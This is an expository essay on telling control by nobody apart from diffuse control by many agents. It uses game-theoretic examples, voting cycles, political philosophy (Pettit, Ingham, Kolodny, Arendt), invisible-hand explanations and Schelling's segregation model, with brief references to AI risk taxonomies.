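# Control by nobody and diffuse control by many agents: how to tell them apart

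## The question, and two cases to test it on

Election results, market prices, the spelling of a language and the collapse of a fishery all result from the acts of many agents (people, firms, states or anything else that can choose), none of whom produced the result alone. Sometimes the agents together seem to have been in control, where control means the ability to steer an outcome towards a goal and correct it when it strays. This is called diffuse control. In other cases nobody seems to have been in control, even though every step was somebody's act. Control by nobody and diffuse control can look much the same from the outside, and the difference between them takes some work to state.

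In a referendum on a country's constitution, no one voter settles the result, and few voters could say what their own ballot added. People still say that the country decided the result. In a second case, several fishing fleets share one stock, each buys larger boats for fear of what the others will catch, and the stock collapses. Each purchase was as deliberate as a vote, and each fleet contributed to the collapse. But the collapse looks like something that happened to the fleets, and it would be odd to say that they decided on it.

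The difference affects what anyone can do about an outcome. Someone who opposes a referendum result can campaign, because changing enough minds would change the result of the next vote. Persuading a fleet owner that overfishing is bad may change nothing, since she may already think so. When one party loses control, another party doesn't necessarily gain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what control consists of, describes voting as a way for people to hold a government to their goals, and points out that several entities can lose control at the same time. So nobody may control a given outcome, and there may be no hidden author to find.

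### Where the question arises

Writers on the long-run future often sort its possible forms by the number of powers in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes one end of this scale. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their representatives set its goals. Bostrom also counts a world without any central government, provided that everyone holds basically the same values, or that a self-enforcing moral code has spread to everyone and is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. In his account, all singletons can solve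 global coordination problems, including arms races and evolutionary pathways that end in dystopia.

A singleton may therefore be a case of diffuse control with billions of participants. Whether a crowd counts as one "agency" depends on whether it steers, and Bostrom's definition does not include a test for that.

The same difficulty turns up in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, an essay on s-risks.org, a site about risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The essay lists three steady states in which history might come to rest:

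- one actor holds all power, which is a singleton;
- several stable centres of power with different values share it, which is a multipolar outcome;
- no actors can shape the universe according to their values, for instance because life from Earth has died out.

The essay treats full cooperation in a multipolar world, where all the powers pursue an agreed compromise, as equivalent to a singleton with compromise values. The classification therefore cannot depend only on the number of powers, because ten powers that agree are classed with one. Ten powers that disagree, all of them alive and capable, may together push the world somewhere none of them wanted. The essay mentions cooperation problems and conflict in this context, and later says that the values of future actors will mutate in many ways before any steady state arrives, but it has no separate category for drift.

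In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes drift as an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi excludes compromises, so a settlement that satisfies no party completely still counts as chosen if the dominant actors could have reached it by bargaining. Without that exclusion, the category would include many treaties and coalition budgets, which identifiable people clearly brought about even though they are often nobody's first choice.

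The same problem arises in some classifications of risks from artificial intelligence, which record both what the agents intended and how many of them there were. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, sorts risks by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Its first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from automated processes for which no one is primarily responsible. Its example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, codes risks by intent and by "polarity", meaning whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions among several. Chin codes gradual loss of control to AI systems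 as unintentional and multi-agent, and geopolitical conflict that grows out of an AI race as unintentional with varying polarity.

Chin also discusses the flash crash, and adds that American regulators traced it to one very large order for stock-index contracts and the algorithmic selling that followed. This need not contradict *TASRA*, because whoever placed the order may have set off the crash without controlling it.

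Other schemes leave the number of agents out of the causes. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies their causes by entity (human or AI), intent and timing. The online guide to the database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists races between developers and failures among interacting systems as subject areas rather than causes. Even recording both intent and number would not distinguish control by nobody from diffuse control, because "several agents, unintended" describes both a crash that nobody could have stopped and one that a few telephone calls between the participants would have prevented.

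### Some terms from game theory

The philosopher Toby Ord sorts lasting dystopias by whether most, some or none of the actors living under them want them. A summary of Ord's scheme on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, attributes the dystopias that nobody wants to a mismatch between individual and collective preferences. It may be best for each person to consume without restraint whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if everyone held back. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has precise terms for this.

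A participant (game theorists usually say "player") is anyone whose choice feeds into the outcome. A strategy is a participant's plan of action. When everyone chooses once and at the same time, a participant's strategy is just her choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for a participant, counting everything she cares about.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Calling a situation an equilibrium doesn't mean it is good. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger give arms races and the tragedy of the commons (the ruin of a shared resource by its users) as examples of perfectly rational agents locked in a Nash equilibrium. They observe that regulating any one agent will not prevent such processes,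 but measures that affect the whole society may.

People can end up in such an equilibrium for different reasons. The EA Forum's summary includes a toy example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but each continues the shocks because anyone who rebelled alone would be killed. If the others stopped enforcing the rules, nobody would have a reason to continue. By contrast, the person who consumes without restraint benefits from doing so even if everyone else holds back.

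One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one participant is better off in it and none is worse off. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if some other available outcome Pareto-dominates it. This is a demanding standard, since even a change that made a million people rich would fail it if one person became slightly poorer.

Finally, a coalition is any subset of the participants considered as acting together. Its members need not have an agreement or even know each other. Three strangers on three continents form a coalition, and the theorist studies what they could bring about if they coordinated. The grand coalition consists of all the participants.

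### Eleven voters and ten producers

Suppose that the eleven members of a village council vote on whether to build a bridge. Each votes for or against, nobody abstains, and the side with at least six votes wins. Each member favours one result and gets a payoff of 1 if it comes about and 0 if it does not. The act of voting does not reduce her payoff. If seven members favour the bridge, four oppose it and all vote accordingly, the council builds it, the seven get 1 each and the four get 0. The example takes the wording of the proposal as given, because in a real referendum whoever drafts the question has some power over the answer, which would reintroduce a single author.

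The other case is a game among ten producers who share a resource, much as the fishing fleets share a stock. All ten choose once, at the same time, whether to expand or restrain, and no producer can bind another. Each producer that expands adds 3 to its own payoff and subtracts 1 from the payoff of every producer, including itself. Restraining changes no one's payoff.

If *m* of the other nine producers expand, a producer that restrains bears the cost of those expansions and gets −*m*. A producer that expands gains 3 and bears the cost of *m* + 1 expansions, including its own, so it gets 3 − (*m* + 1) = 2 − *m*. Expanding therefore leaves a producer better off by 2, whatever *m* is.

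| Other producers that expand | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

A producer that considers its own payoff therefore expands, whatever it expects the others to do. All ten reason this way, so each ends with 3 − 10 = −7, when each would have had 0 if all ten had held back. Each expansion adds 3 to the group's total and subtracts 10, so the ten together lose 70.

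Universal expansion is a Nash equilibrium, because a producer that switched to restraint on its own would fall from −7 to −9. It is also Pareto-dominated, since every producer would be 7 better off if all restrained. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because a single producer that expanded would go from 0 to 2, while the other nine would fall to −1 each. Returning from there to universal restraint would not be a Pareto improvement, because the producer that had expanded would lose its 2.

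The council resembles the producers. A member never does worse by voting for the result she favours, because switching her vote would either leave the result unchanged or make the other side win. Honest voting is thus a Nash equilibrium at any tally, just as universal expansion is. In both cases many participants act at once, each has a good reason for what she does, and none has to know what the others are doing. Both groups are in equilibrium, so equilibrium cannot be what makes the bridge the council's doing and the loss of 70 nobody's.

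Four other features might separate them. One is intention. On this view, an outcome is nobody's doing if none of the participants, alone or together, meant to bring it about. Another is preference, so that an outcome is nobody's if every participant would have preferred some other available outcome. A third is whether some coalition of the participants could have redirected the outcome, in which case people control it. The last is whether any single participant made a difference, meaning that the outcome would have changed if she alone had acted otherwise.

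## What control adds to influence

Control must require something besides the sum of individual influences, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Each of the ten producers influences the outcome, since its expansion takes 1 from everybody's payoff. No council member had that kind of influence, because the vote for the bridge was seven to four and would have had the same result if any one member had switched sides. If control were just influence added up, the producers would have more of it than the council, but the council seems to have more.

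### Three accounts

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A driver controls a car because she can make it turn left, turn right or stop as she likes. She doesn't have to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states. So B must have more than one state, and A must want something. A also needs information. In a lecture, Dennett (2019) described a pilot who flies a drone from the ground and depends on constant feedback about what each push of the joystick has done. If engineers moved all of the pilot's work on board, no agent except the drone itself would control it.

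The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines control as influence that imposes a direction or pattern on a process. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, repeats an example from Pettit's book *On the People's Terms*. Someone who waves his hands at a crossroads influences the traffic by causing chaos, while a police officer who does the same controls the traffic because she gives it a pattern. Taken literally, the definition is broad, since a river also imposes a direction on a drifting boat.

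*Elbow Room* and *On the People's Terms* both treat control as a relation between a controller and something controlled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead defines it by the controller's goals, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner who wanted to win wasn't in control either, because she couldn't win reliably. In another of the paper's examples, a farmer who can't cook may have full control of his fields on Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room*, but he still goes hungry after a good harvest, so he isn't in control of what he cares about.

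For outcomes with many authors this is a useful change. The fishing fleets may each have had perfect control of their boats.

### What the council has and the producers lack

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four requirements for an "entity", meaning anyone or anything that can set goals, to be in control. It must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worthwhile. It must have a working control loop, in which it senses the situation, decides on a response, carries it out and senses again. It also needs "requisite variety", the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough possible responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with mild weather but not a blizzard lacks requisite variety, as does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.

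The last requirement is that if the parts have goals of their own, those goals must fit the goal of the whole well enough. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, and it can pay a bonus to make sure that they do. It doesn't have to decide how they take each bend, or care whether one of them spends his evenings learning the guitar. Rules that control the drivers more tightly also limit what they can do when something unexpected happens.

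The council can meet all four requirements if it sits every year. Its members vote to set the goal of building the bridge, then learn what the work is costing, and can vote again to stop it. A council that met once in thirty years would learn and act too slowly to correct much.

Suppose the ten producers also play their game every year, and each considers only the current year's payoff. They can all see the losses, and each is free to change course. Each producer runs its own control loop, and each decides to expand. The ten never set a goal together, and their individual goals conflict.

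The result depends little on what would be good for the producers, as changing the cost of expansion shows. Suppose each expansion costs every producer *c* instead of 1. A producer that expands gains 3 − *c*, so it expands whenever *c* is below 3. The group gains 3 − 10*c* from each expansion, so it does better with restraint whenever *c* is above 0.3. Between 0.3 and 3, the group's loss from each expansion rises by 10 for every increase of 1 in *c*, yet no producer changes its behaviour. At *c* = 2, each producer ends the year with 3 − 20 = −17 and expands again the next year. In the council, by contrast, two of the seven supporters could have stopped the bridge by changing their minds.

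### Control without a group mind

The council has a chair, minutes and a rule for counting votes, so we can reasonably say that it sets goals. It is harder to say this of a crowd. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* takes a broad view and counts even scattered communities as entities. One of its examples is Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who began publishing under that single invented name in the 1930s and set out to give modern mathematics a rigorous foundation. They met regularly and criticised every draft together. Another example is mathematics as a whole, which has no membership list and never adopted a goal. The paper argues that an observer can still infer that the field pursues mathematical truth from what mathematicians do.

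Its largest case is humanity, which has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Humanity's goals emerge from billions of people interacting through culture, markets and the competition of ideas. The paper still treats humanity as capable of control and gives the ozone layer as an example. People detected that it was thinning, decided together to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer gradually began to recover.

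The ozone case is good evidence that control is possible on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that humanity can have control without an authority, since governments negotiated and enforced the ban. A sceptic could say that a coordinated group of states exercised the control and that most of humanity merely benefited. The paper also leaves for later work the situations in which several entities react to one another's choices, as the fleets and the producers do.

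It is easier to understand how a crowd could have control if we loosen our idea of what it takes to have a will. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) argues that control depends on what would happen if the controller wanted something. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker wants to keep his job, so he would adopt any monetary policy the autocrat favoured. The autocrat finds monetary policy dull and has no opinion about it, but he already controls it, as a rider controls a horse that she allows to wander.

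Ingham extends this to a whole people, who control policy if the government would enact whatever policy was their collective will. They can have this control even if most citizens have no view on most questions, but they must be capable of having one. An autocrat in a coma lacks that capability and so controls nothing. Without the capability requirement, mountains and rivers would control their surroundings, because the surroundings would obey them in some imaginary world where they had desires.

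If a people's collective will is what most of them want, they need no group mind in addition to their own minds. Some groups reach views that differ from their members' own, as when three judges vote separately on each element of a case and arrive at a verdict that most of them reject. But popular control, on Ingham's account, requires only people who can form wishes, a way of combining those wishes, and a government that would act on the result.

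Ingham accepts an awkward consequence of the account. An adviser who could make the autocrat want any policy the adviser wanted would control policy through the autocrat. Similarly, an elite that could make the public want anything would control whatever the public controls. Ingham replies that influence over opinion is much more common than control over it. Voters who follow their party on a bill may just be treating the party's position as information about the bill. He therefore reserves the term "popular rule" for cases in which the people control policy and nobody else controls what they want.

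### Equal shares

Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, makes a state's legitimacy depend on how far the people control the order it imposes on them. Such control requires more than a majority getting its way. Every citizen must have an individual share of influence. That influence must be unconditioned, so that it doesn't lapse when some official or powerful group stops tolerating it, and efficacious, so that it moves the government. It must also push the state in a direction acceptable to the people, or at least to those prepared to live on equal terms with others. In such a state, a woman who finds a new road running past her house can put it down to tough luck rather than a hostile will.

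Pettit uses "acceptable" to mean what people are in fact disposed to accept, which is a demanding standard. Ingham wonders what direction of policy would suit both a hedge fund manager and a worker on an assembly line. Pettit's answer relies on public debate. If people may offer only reasons that everyone can regard as relevant, their arguments will gradually produce shared norms, even where they still disagree about policy. Those norms then rule out some policies and some ways of choosing among the rest.

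Ingham objects that this achieves less than Pettit promises. A policy can respect every norm that all citizens share and still violate, for each citizen, some other norm that she holds and others don't, so everyone might find the policy unacceptable.

Ingham also constructs a case in which the government responds to a citizen in the wrong direction. The government can choose policy *x*, *y* or *z*, and likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*. There are two citizens. Both accept the principles of efficiency, which allows all three policies, and equal opportunity, which allows only *x* and *y*. The second citizen also believes in rewarding merit, which for her leaves only *y*. The shared principles exclude *z*, so the government chooses *x*, and the second citizen objects.

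She then gives up merit and equal opportunity and adopts a principle of helping the worst off, which allows only *x*, the government's current policy. But efficiency is the only principle that the two citizens still share, so the government is free to switch to *z*, and it does. Her change of mind made a difference, but it led the government to drop the policy that she had just come to support.

The case is somewhat contrived, because her new principle also rules out *z*, and a citizen who held to everything her principles imply would still share a norm against *z*. Even so, the case clearly separates influence from control. Ingham also proves that under popular control as Pettit models it, either the government sometimes responds in this perverse way or a single citizen's views determine its policy.

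Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, defends democracy without claiming that the people govern themselves. *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) bases the case on social equality, arguing that democracy is an important part of a society in which nobody stands above or below anybody else.

Mladenović (2016), in *Justifying Democracy and Its Authority*, reconstructs Kolodny's argument. People can't opt out of political decisions, which the state treats as final and backs with force. If some people had more say over these decisions than others, they would be the others' superiors, and an equal opportunity for influence prevents this. A citizen who ignores a democratic decision takes that opportunity away from the others and so sets herself above them. Mladenović objects that Kolodny assumes the link between social equality and democracy that he needs to prove.

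Kolodny also distinguishes having influence over a decision from getting the decision one wants. A benevolent despot, or an official who polled a representative sample, might give people what they want without letting them decide. So even when an outcome suits everybody, the despot may be the only one who had control over it.

Equal influence doesn't prove control either. Mladenović points out that a lottery counts as democratic on the weaker version of Kolodny's definition, because everyone has the same opportunity for influence, which is none. Nobody in a lottery rules over anyone else, and nobody steers the result. The ten producers also have equal influence, but each of them has some.

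### When majorities go round in a circle

Even citizens with equal votes and firm opinions may have no collective will for a government to follow. Suppose a committee of three council members is choosing between a bridge, a ferry and a road round the lake.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Bridge | Ferry | Road |
| Ben | Ferry | Road | Bridge |
| Cleo | Road | Bridge | Ferry |

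Ada and Cleo prefer the bridge to the ferry, Ada and Ben prefer the ferry to the road, and Ben and Cleo prefer the road to the bridge. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would rather have the same alternative.

The winner depends on the order of voting. If the committee first votes between the ferry and the road, the ferry wins that vote but then loses to the bridge. If it starts with the bridge and the ferry, the final winner is the road, and if it starts with the road and the bridge, the final winner is the ferry. A chair who sets the order can therefore get whichever result she wants, which is almost exactly how Dennett defines control.

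The chair can still control the outcome when members look ahead. When the bridge comes last, Ben can see that it would beat the ferry but not the road, so he votes for the road in the first round, and the road wins. A chair who expects this only has to choose a different order, since each order still produces a different winner.

If no one chooses the order, the result may be under nobody's control. Suppose an old rule requires the committee to take proposals alphabetically, and everyone votes sincerely. The road wins because "bridge" and "ferry" come before it in the alphabet.

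In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used such cycles to argue against popular rule. As Ingham summarises the objection, if each of three policies loses to another, we cannot tell which is the will of the majority, and the idea of popular rule becomes incoherent. Ingham sets the problem aside and assumes that some repaired definition of popular control would survive it.

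Richard McKelvey had already shown in 1976 that a cycle of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, except in special cases where one policy cannot be defeated by any alternative. His result applies when policies vary along two or more dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of military spending, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal.

A series like that can even end with an option that every member likes less than the one they started with. Suppose the committee's list also includes a slower ferry at the same price, which each member ranks just below the ordinary ferry. A majority votes to replace the ordinary ferry with the bridge, a majority then votes to replace the bridge with the road, and Ada and Ben then vote to replace the road with the slower ferry.

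How much this matters depends partly on how often cycles occur. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie reexamined the historical episodes in which Riker had found cycles, several from American politics before the Civil War, and argued that the evidence didn't support Riker's reading. He concluded that cycles are rare and seldom important.

One reason to expect this is that majority preferences don't form a cycle when people see the options as lying along a single line and prefer those nearer to their favourite. If Cleo, who likes the road best, had put the ferry second and the bridge last, the ferry would have beaten each of the others by two votes to one, and the order of voting would not have mattered.

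Mackie's evidence rebuts the claim that popular control is usually an illusion, but it can't show that a given vote was free of a cycle. The eleven council members had only two options, so their vote could not contain a cycle, but there may have been one among the options that never reached the ballot. It seems that a people can control some choices and not others, and that within a cycle they lose control to whoever sets the agenda, if anyone does.

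### Rule by nobody

The alphabetical rule leaves the committee with a road it has to pay for and no one to blame. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist, thought this kind of situation was dangerous. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, and warned that it is still rule and can become one of the cruellest and most tyrannical forms of it. She argued in *On Violence* (1970) that if a tyrant is a ruler who need not answer for what he does, then rule by nobody is worse, because no one is left who could be asked to answer.

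Arendt's warning qualifies what Kolodny's view might seem to promise, because people with no master above them can still have very little freedom to act. No one gives the producers orders, for example, but a producer that stopped expanding would lose 2 every year. Control by nobody therefore still puts people under pressure, but no one decided to impose it, and they can't relieve it by petitioning, persuading or replacing someone responsible.

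### Can a process be in control?

Perhaps the pressure itself should be called a controller, since some processes with no one in charge correct deviations very reliably. Suppose that at a price of *p* buyers want 100 − *p* tonnes of fish and sellers offer *p* tonnes. The two amounts match at a price of 50. At 40, buyers want 60 tonnes but sellers offer only 40, so buyers bid against one another and the price rises back toward 50. Natural selection acts similarly on the number of eggs a bird lays. If birds hatch more chicks than they can feed, chicks starve, and later generations lay fewer eggs.

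Under Dennett's definition, a controller must want something, so neither process counts as control. Both regulate, as a thermostat does, and a person sets the thermostat's target.

Dennett's own philosophy of mind makes this verdict less secure. He holds that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior well, and he has applied this even to thermostats. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* relies on the same idea when it attributes a goal to mathematics. By that reasoning, one could say that the fish market "wants" to sell every fish brought to it. Pettit's general definition does not rule this out, because selection certainly imposes a direction on a population of birds.

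Pointing out that a market has no centre doesn't help either. The philosopher Ismael discusses Dennett's claim that the brain also has no centre, and that its separate subsystems produce coordinated behaviour without a supervisor. On that view, if control required a supervisor, people wouldn't control their own arms.

A better reason for the verdict is that these processes can't choose among targets. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the room back to 20 after a cold front arrives, but when demand for fish rises to 120 − *p*, the market price moves from 50 to 60 and stays there. The market can still be said to aim at matching supply with demand. But it can't replace that aim with another, however badly the aim turns out, so it fails the requirement that an entity be able to reset its goals. It also doesn't fit Dennett's phrase "whichever of its normal states", because circumstances leave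 it only one state to move towards. A person, by contrast, can decide to lower her arm instead of raising it, even though her brain has no supervisor.

Mathematics is a closer case. Mathematicians argue about what is worth proving, and if enough of them changed their minds, the field would turn to other questions, even though they never voted on a goal for it. Its direction depends on what its members want that direction to be. The price of fish also depends on what buyers want, specifically on how much each of them is willing to buy at a given price. Every buyer would also like fish to be cheaper, but that wish doesn't affect the price.

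Buyers may still control other things through the same market. If most of them want cod instead of herring, boats will fish for cod, and will return to herring when tastes change back. That looks like diffuse control over which fish the fleets land, although buyers control neither the price nor the size of the stock. An entity can be in control of one goal and not of another, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also holds, so the question of who is in control has to be asked separately for each result.

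An outsider can also put a process to use. A breeder who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs takes over selection and gives it a target, which she can change next spring. A government does much the same with a market when it limits the total fish catch and lets fleets trade shares in it. Trading still determines which boats go out, but within a limit the government sets to control how many fish stay in the sea.

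## Did anyone intend the outcome?

Selection and trade would still have had results without the breeder or the government, but nobody would have aimed at those results. By the criterion of intention, nobody controls an outcome if no participant aimed at it, alone or with others.

The criterion works for the council and the producers. Seven council members wanted a bridge and voted for one. Each producer wanted to be better off by 2, and none wanted the group to lose 70.

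### Ferguson, Engels and the invisible hand

As early as 1767, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He thought that people try to remove an inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage, and arrive at ends they had not anticipated. He doubted the legends in which a wise founder lays down a nation's laws. But the absence of a founder can't show that nobody was in control, because voters in a referendum control the result together without following one person's plan.

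In *Engels to J. Bloch*, a letter of September 1890, Friedrich Engels compared history to a body on which countless forces act at once. If one person pushes a crate north with a force of 3 and another pushes it east with a force of 4, the crate moves somewhat north of east, as if a single force of 5 had pushed it in a direction neither person chose. In history, Engels wrote, everyone else obstructs what each individual wants, and the result is "something which no one willed". He added that the separate wills do not therefore equal zero, since each contributes to the result and is to that extent included in it.

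A result can reflect everyone's will even if no one intended it. If the first person stopped pushing the crate, it would go due east, so her push affects the result, although that result was not her goal. The same is true of everyone else pushing the crate: they all had influence over its direction without getting the one they wanted.

Engels also called the result an "average or common resultant", although an average and a sum can be very different. Each producer would most like to be the only one expanding that year, so on average the producers want one expansion, but their acts add up to ten expansions. When negotiators split the difference between their demands, the result is closer to an average, and it may be just as true that none of them willed it.

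The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit defined the idea in "Invisible-Hand Explanations" (1978), borrowing Adam Smith's phrase. In her account, as presented in Curren's *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987), an invisible-hand explanation identifies a mechanism that could have produced a designed-looking social pattern without a designer. In the main version, the mechanism combines the actions of many people who are pursuing their own affairs and neither foresee nor intend the pattern.

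Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, illustrates this with the 1771 account of the end of slavery by John Millar, a disciple of Smith. Owners at first kept a few slaves near the house and watched them work. Conquests brought in more slaves, whom the owners had to house further away, and with less supervision the slaves produced less. Coercion grew more expensive, until owners found it cheaper to pay slaves in proportion to their work. In Millar's account, slavery ended because each owner made a similar choice to save money, not because a church or great man abolished it or because the owners agreed to end it.

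Ullmann-Margalit also described an evolutionary version, in which customs survive because they serve the society that has them. For example, the rain ceremonies of the Hopi may have lasted because they regularly brought a scattered people together. *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) argues that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners fail to distinguish the two versions. Showing that a custom arose without a plan is not evidence that it survived because it was useful.

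### A pattern that nobody sought

*Dynamic Models of Segregation*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1971), gives a clear case of mild individual aims adding up to a drastic outcome. Schelling placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line, in random order, to represent people of two colours. Each person counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbours and wants at least half of these eight to share their colour. At the start, 26 of the 70 are dissatisfied. They take turns moving to the nearest place where half their neighbours will share their colour, and nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

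After two rounds everyone is content, and the line consists of six solid blocks with about 12 members each. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours are the same colour as that person, although nobody asked for more than 50%. If stars and zeros had alternated along the line, everyone would have had four like neighbours out of eight and been equally content.

One move can prompt others. When a star leaves a place full of zeros, any star still there loses a neighbour of its own kind and may now want to leave too. Where the star arrives, other stars gain one, and nearby zeros may find themselves in a minority.

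Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about 30% of the squares empty and each person's neighbourhood made up of the eight surrounding squares. When everyone wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When everyone wanted half, the ratio was about 4 to 1 or higher. In one run, the number of people with no unlike neighbours rose from 13 to 54 out of 138.

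When people demand a larger share of neighbours of their own colour, more of them are dissatisfied at the start, each person who moves ends up among more of their own colour, and each move unsettles more people who had been content. Segregation therefore rises steeply as the demanded share goes from about 35% to 50%.

Someone who saw only the final pattern might conclude that the stars couldn't bear to live near zeros. Schelling warned that we usually can't infer people's motives from such patterns. He also rejected the idea that a pattern "foreseen and intended by no one" might still express the popular will, since depressions do not reflect a universal desire for lower incomes. Even a preference for mixed neighbourhoods may not prevent segregation. People who would like a few neighbours from the other group, but refuse to be in the minority, move towards the edge of their own group's area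 and never cross it.

The model leaves out organised discrimination and differences in income, and Schelling accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied. According to *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of online notes, the model has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. Schelling set up the model so that nobody in it intended the blocks of stars and zeros, but in a real city with the same pattern, many people may have intended it.

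### Agreed results that nobody aimed at

People may have controlled an outcome even if none of them aimed at it. Suppose that three parties in a coalition have 90 million to divide among hospitals, roads and schools. Each wants 60 million for its own favourite and 15 million for each of the others. After bargaining, they settle on 30 million for each. No party aimed at equal shares, and each thinks the budget is poor. But they chose it together, and if one party's priorities changed, it would press for a different split next year. Assadi would also count the budget as chosen, because it lies within what he calls the parties' "bargaining range".

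A defender of the criterion can reply that each party did intend the budget by the time it signed. This seems fair, and it means that an aim can be a plan people have agreed on as well as what each of them wanted at the start. The reply is harder to make when people agree on a procedure before anyone knows the result.

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if three premises hold: the defendant had a duty to take care, he was negligent, and his negligence caused the harm. The judges have agreed to settle each premise by majority vote.

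| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each judge rejects a different premise and therefore thinks that the defendant owes nothing. But every premise passes by two votes to one, so the court awards damages. No judge aimed at this result, and all three think it is wrong.

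The court could have voted on damages directly. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe that in most cases it makes no difference whether judges vote issue by issue or on the case as a whole. When it does, both methods have drawbacks. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) presents Pettit's version, in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice and all reject it, although a majority accepts each criterion in its favour. Following their votes on the criteria would mean making a sacrifice that each of them rejects, while following their votes on the sacrifice itself would contradict the criteria they have endorsed as a group.

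Requiring more than two-thirds support for each premise would protect the judges from this result. If fewer than a third of them reject each of three premises, then not all of them can have rejected a premise, so at least one judge accepts all three and favours damages. On a panel of three, every premise would need a unanimous vote. The remedy doesn't work for every kind of decision. Nehring proves that when a decision requires at least two criteria out of four, any method of settling the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous view, unless one person's judgement decides everything.

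The judges didn't intend the award, but they intended the rule that produced it and had a reason to follow that rule. Nehring argues that overriding a group's unanimous view is hard to justify when its members are deciding in their own interest, but that this objection loses its force when they share a responsibility, as judges do. The plaintiff can ask the court for a decision that follows from its findings, whatever each judge thinks of the total.

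People can intend a rule without controlling its result. If the judges had agreed to toss a coin, they would have controlled how the case was settled, but nobody would have controlled who won. The vote on the premises is different because the award depends on what the judges believe. If Judge 1 had doubted that there was a duty of care, the court would have denied damages.

It also matters whether people can reverse a result they didn't expect. Suppose the three parties vote on their budget line by line. Two of them want only 15 million for hospitals, so hospitals get 15 million, and roads and schools each get 15 million in the same way. The total is 45 million, although every party wanted to spend 90. Parties that can see the total and reopen the vote still control the budget. If a rule forbids them to reopen it, they are stuck with a total that none of them chose.

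### Wanting, foreseeing and approving

The criterion also fails in the other direction, because someone may intend an outcome that nobody controls. Suppose that one of the ten producers hates the rest and expands in order to ruin them. The group loses 70 as before, but she didn't influence the other nine, who would have expanded anyway. If she had held back, the group would still have lost 63, so the political theorist Brian Barry would call her success luck.

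Curren deals with such cases in a footnote. A trader may foresee that the price of beets will rise to a certain level, or even try to push it there, without any power over it. Curren therefore proposes that an invisible-hand explanation need only rule out a person or group that combines power, effort and foresight. The malicious producer foresees the loss and tries to cause it, but she lacks the power to bring about all of it.

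The amendment still doesn't separate the judges from ordinary producers. If the judges know one another's opinions, they can foresee the award, and together they have the power to make it. The producers can also foresee their loss, and together they can cause it. No one in either group is trying to bring about the result. The groups differ in that the judges have adopted a way to settle the question, while the producers have made no joint decision.

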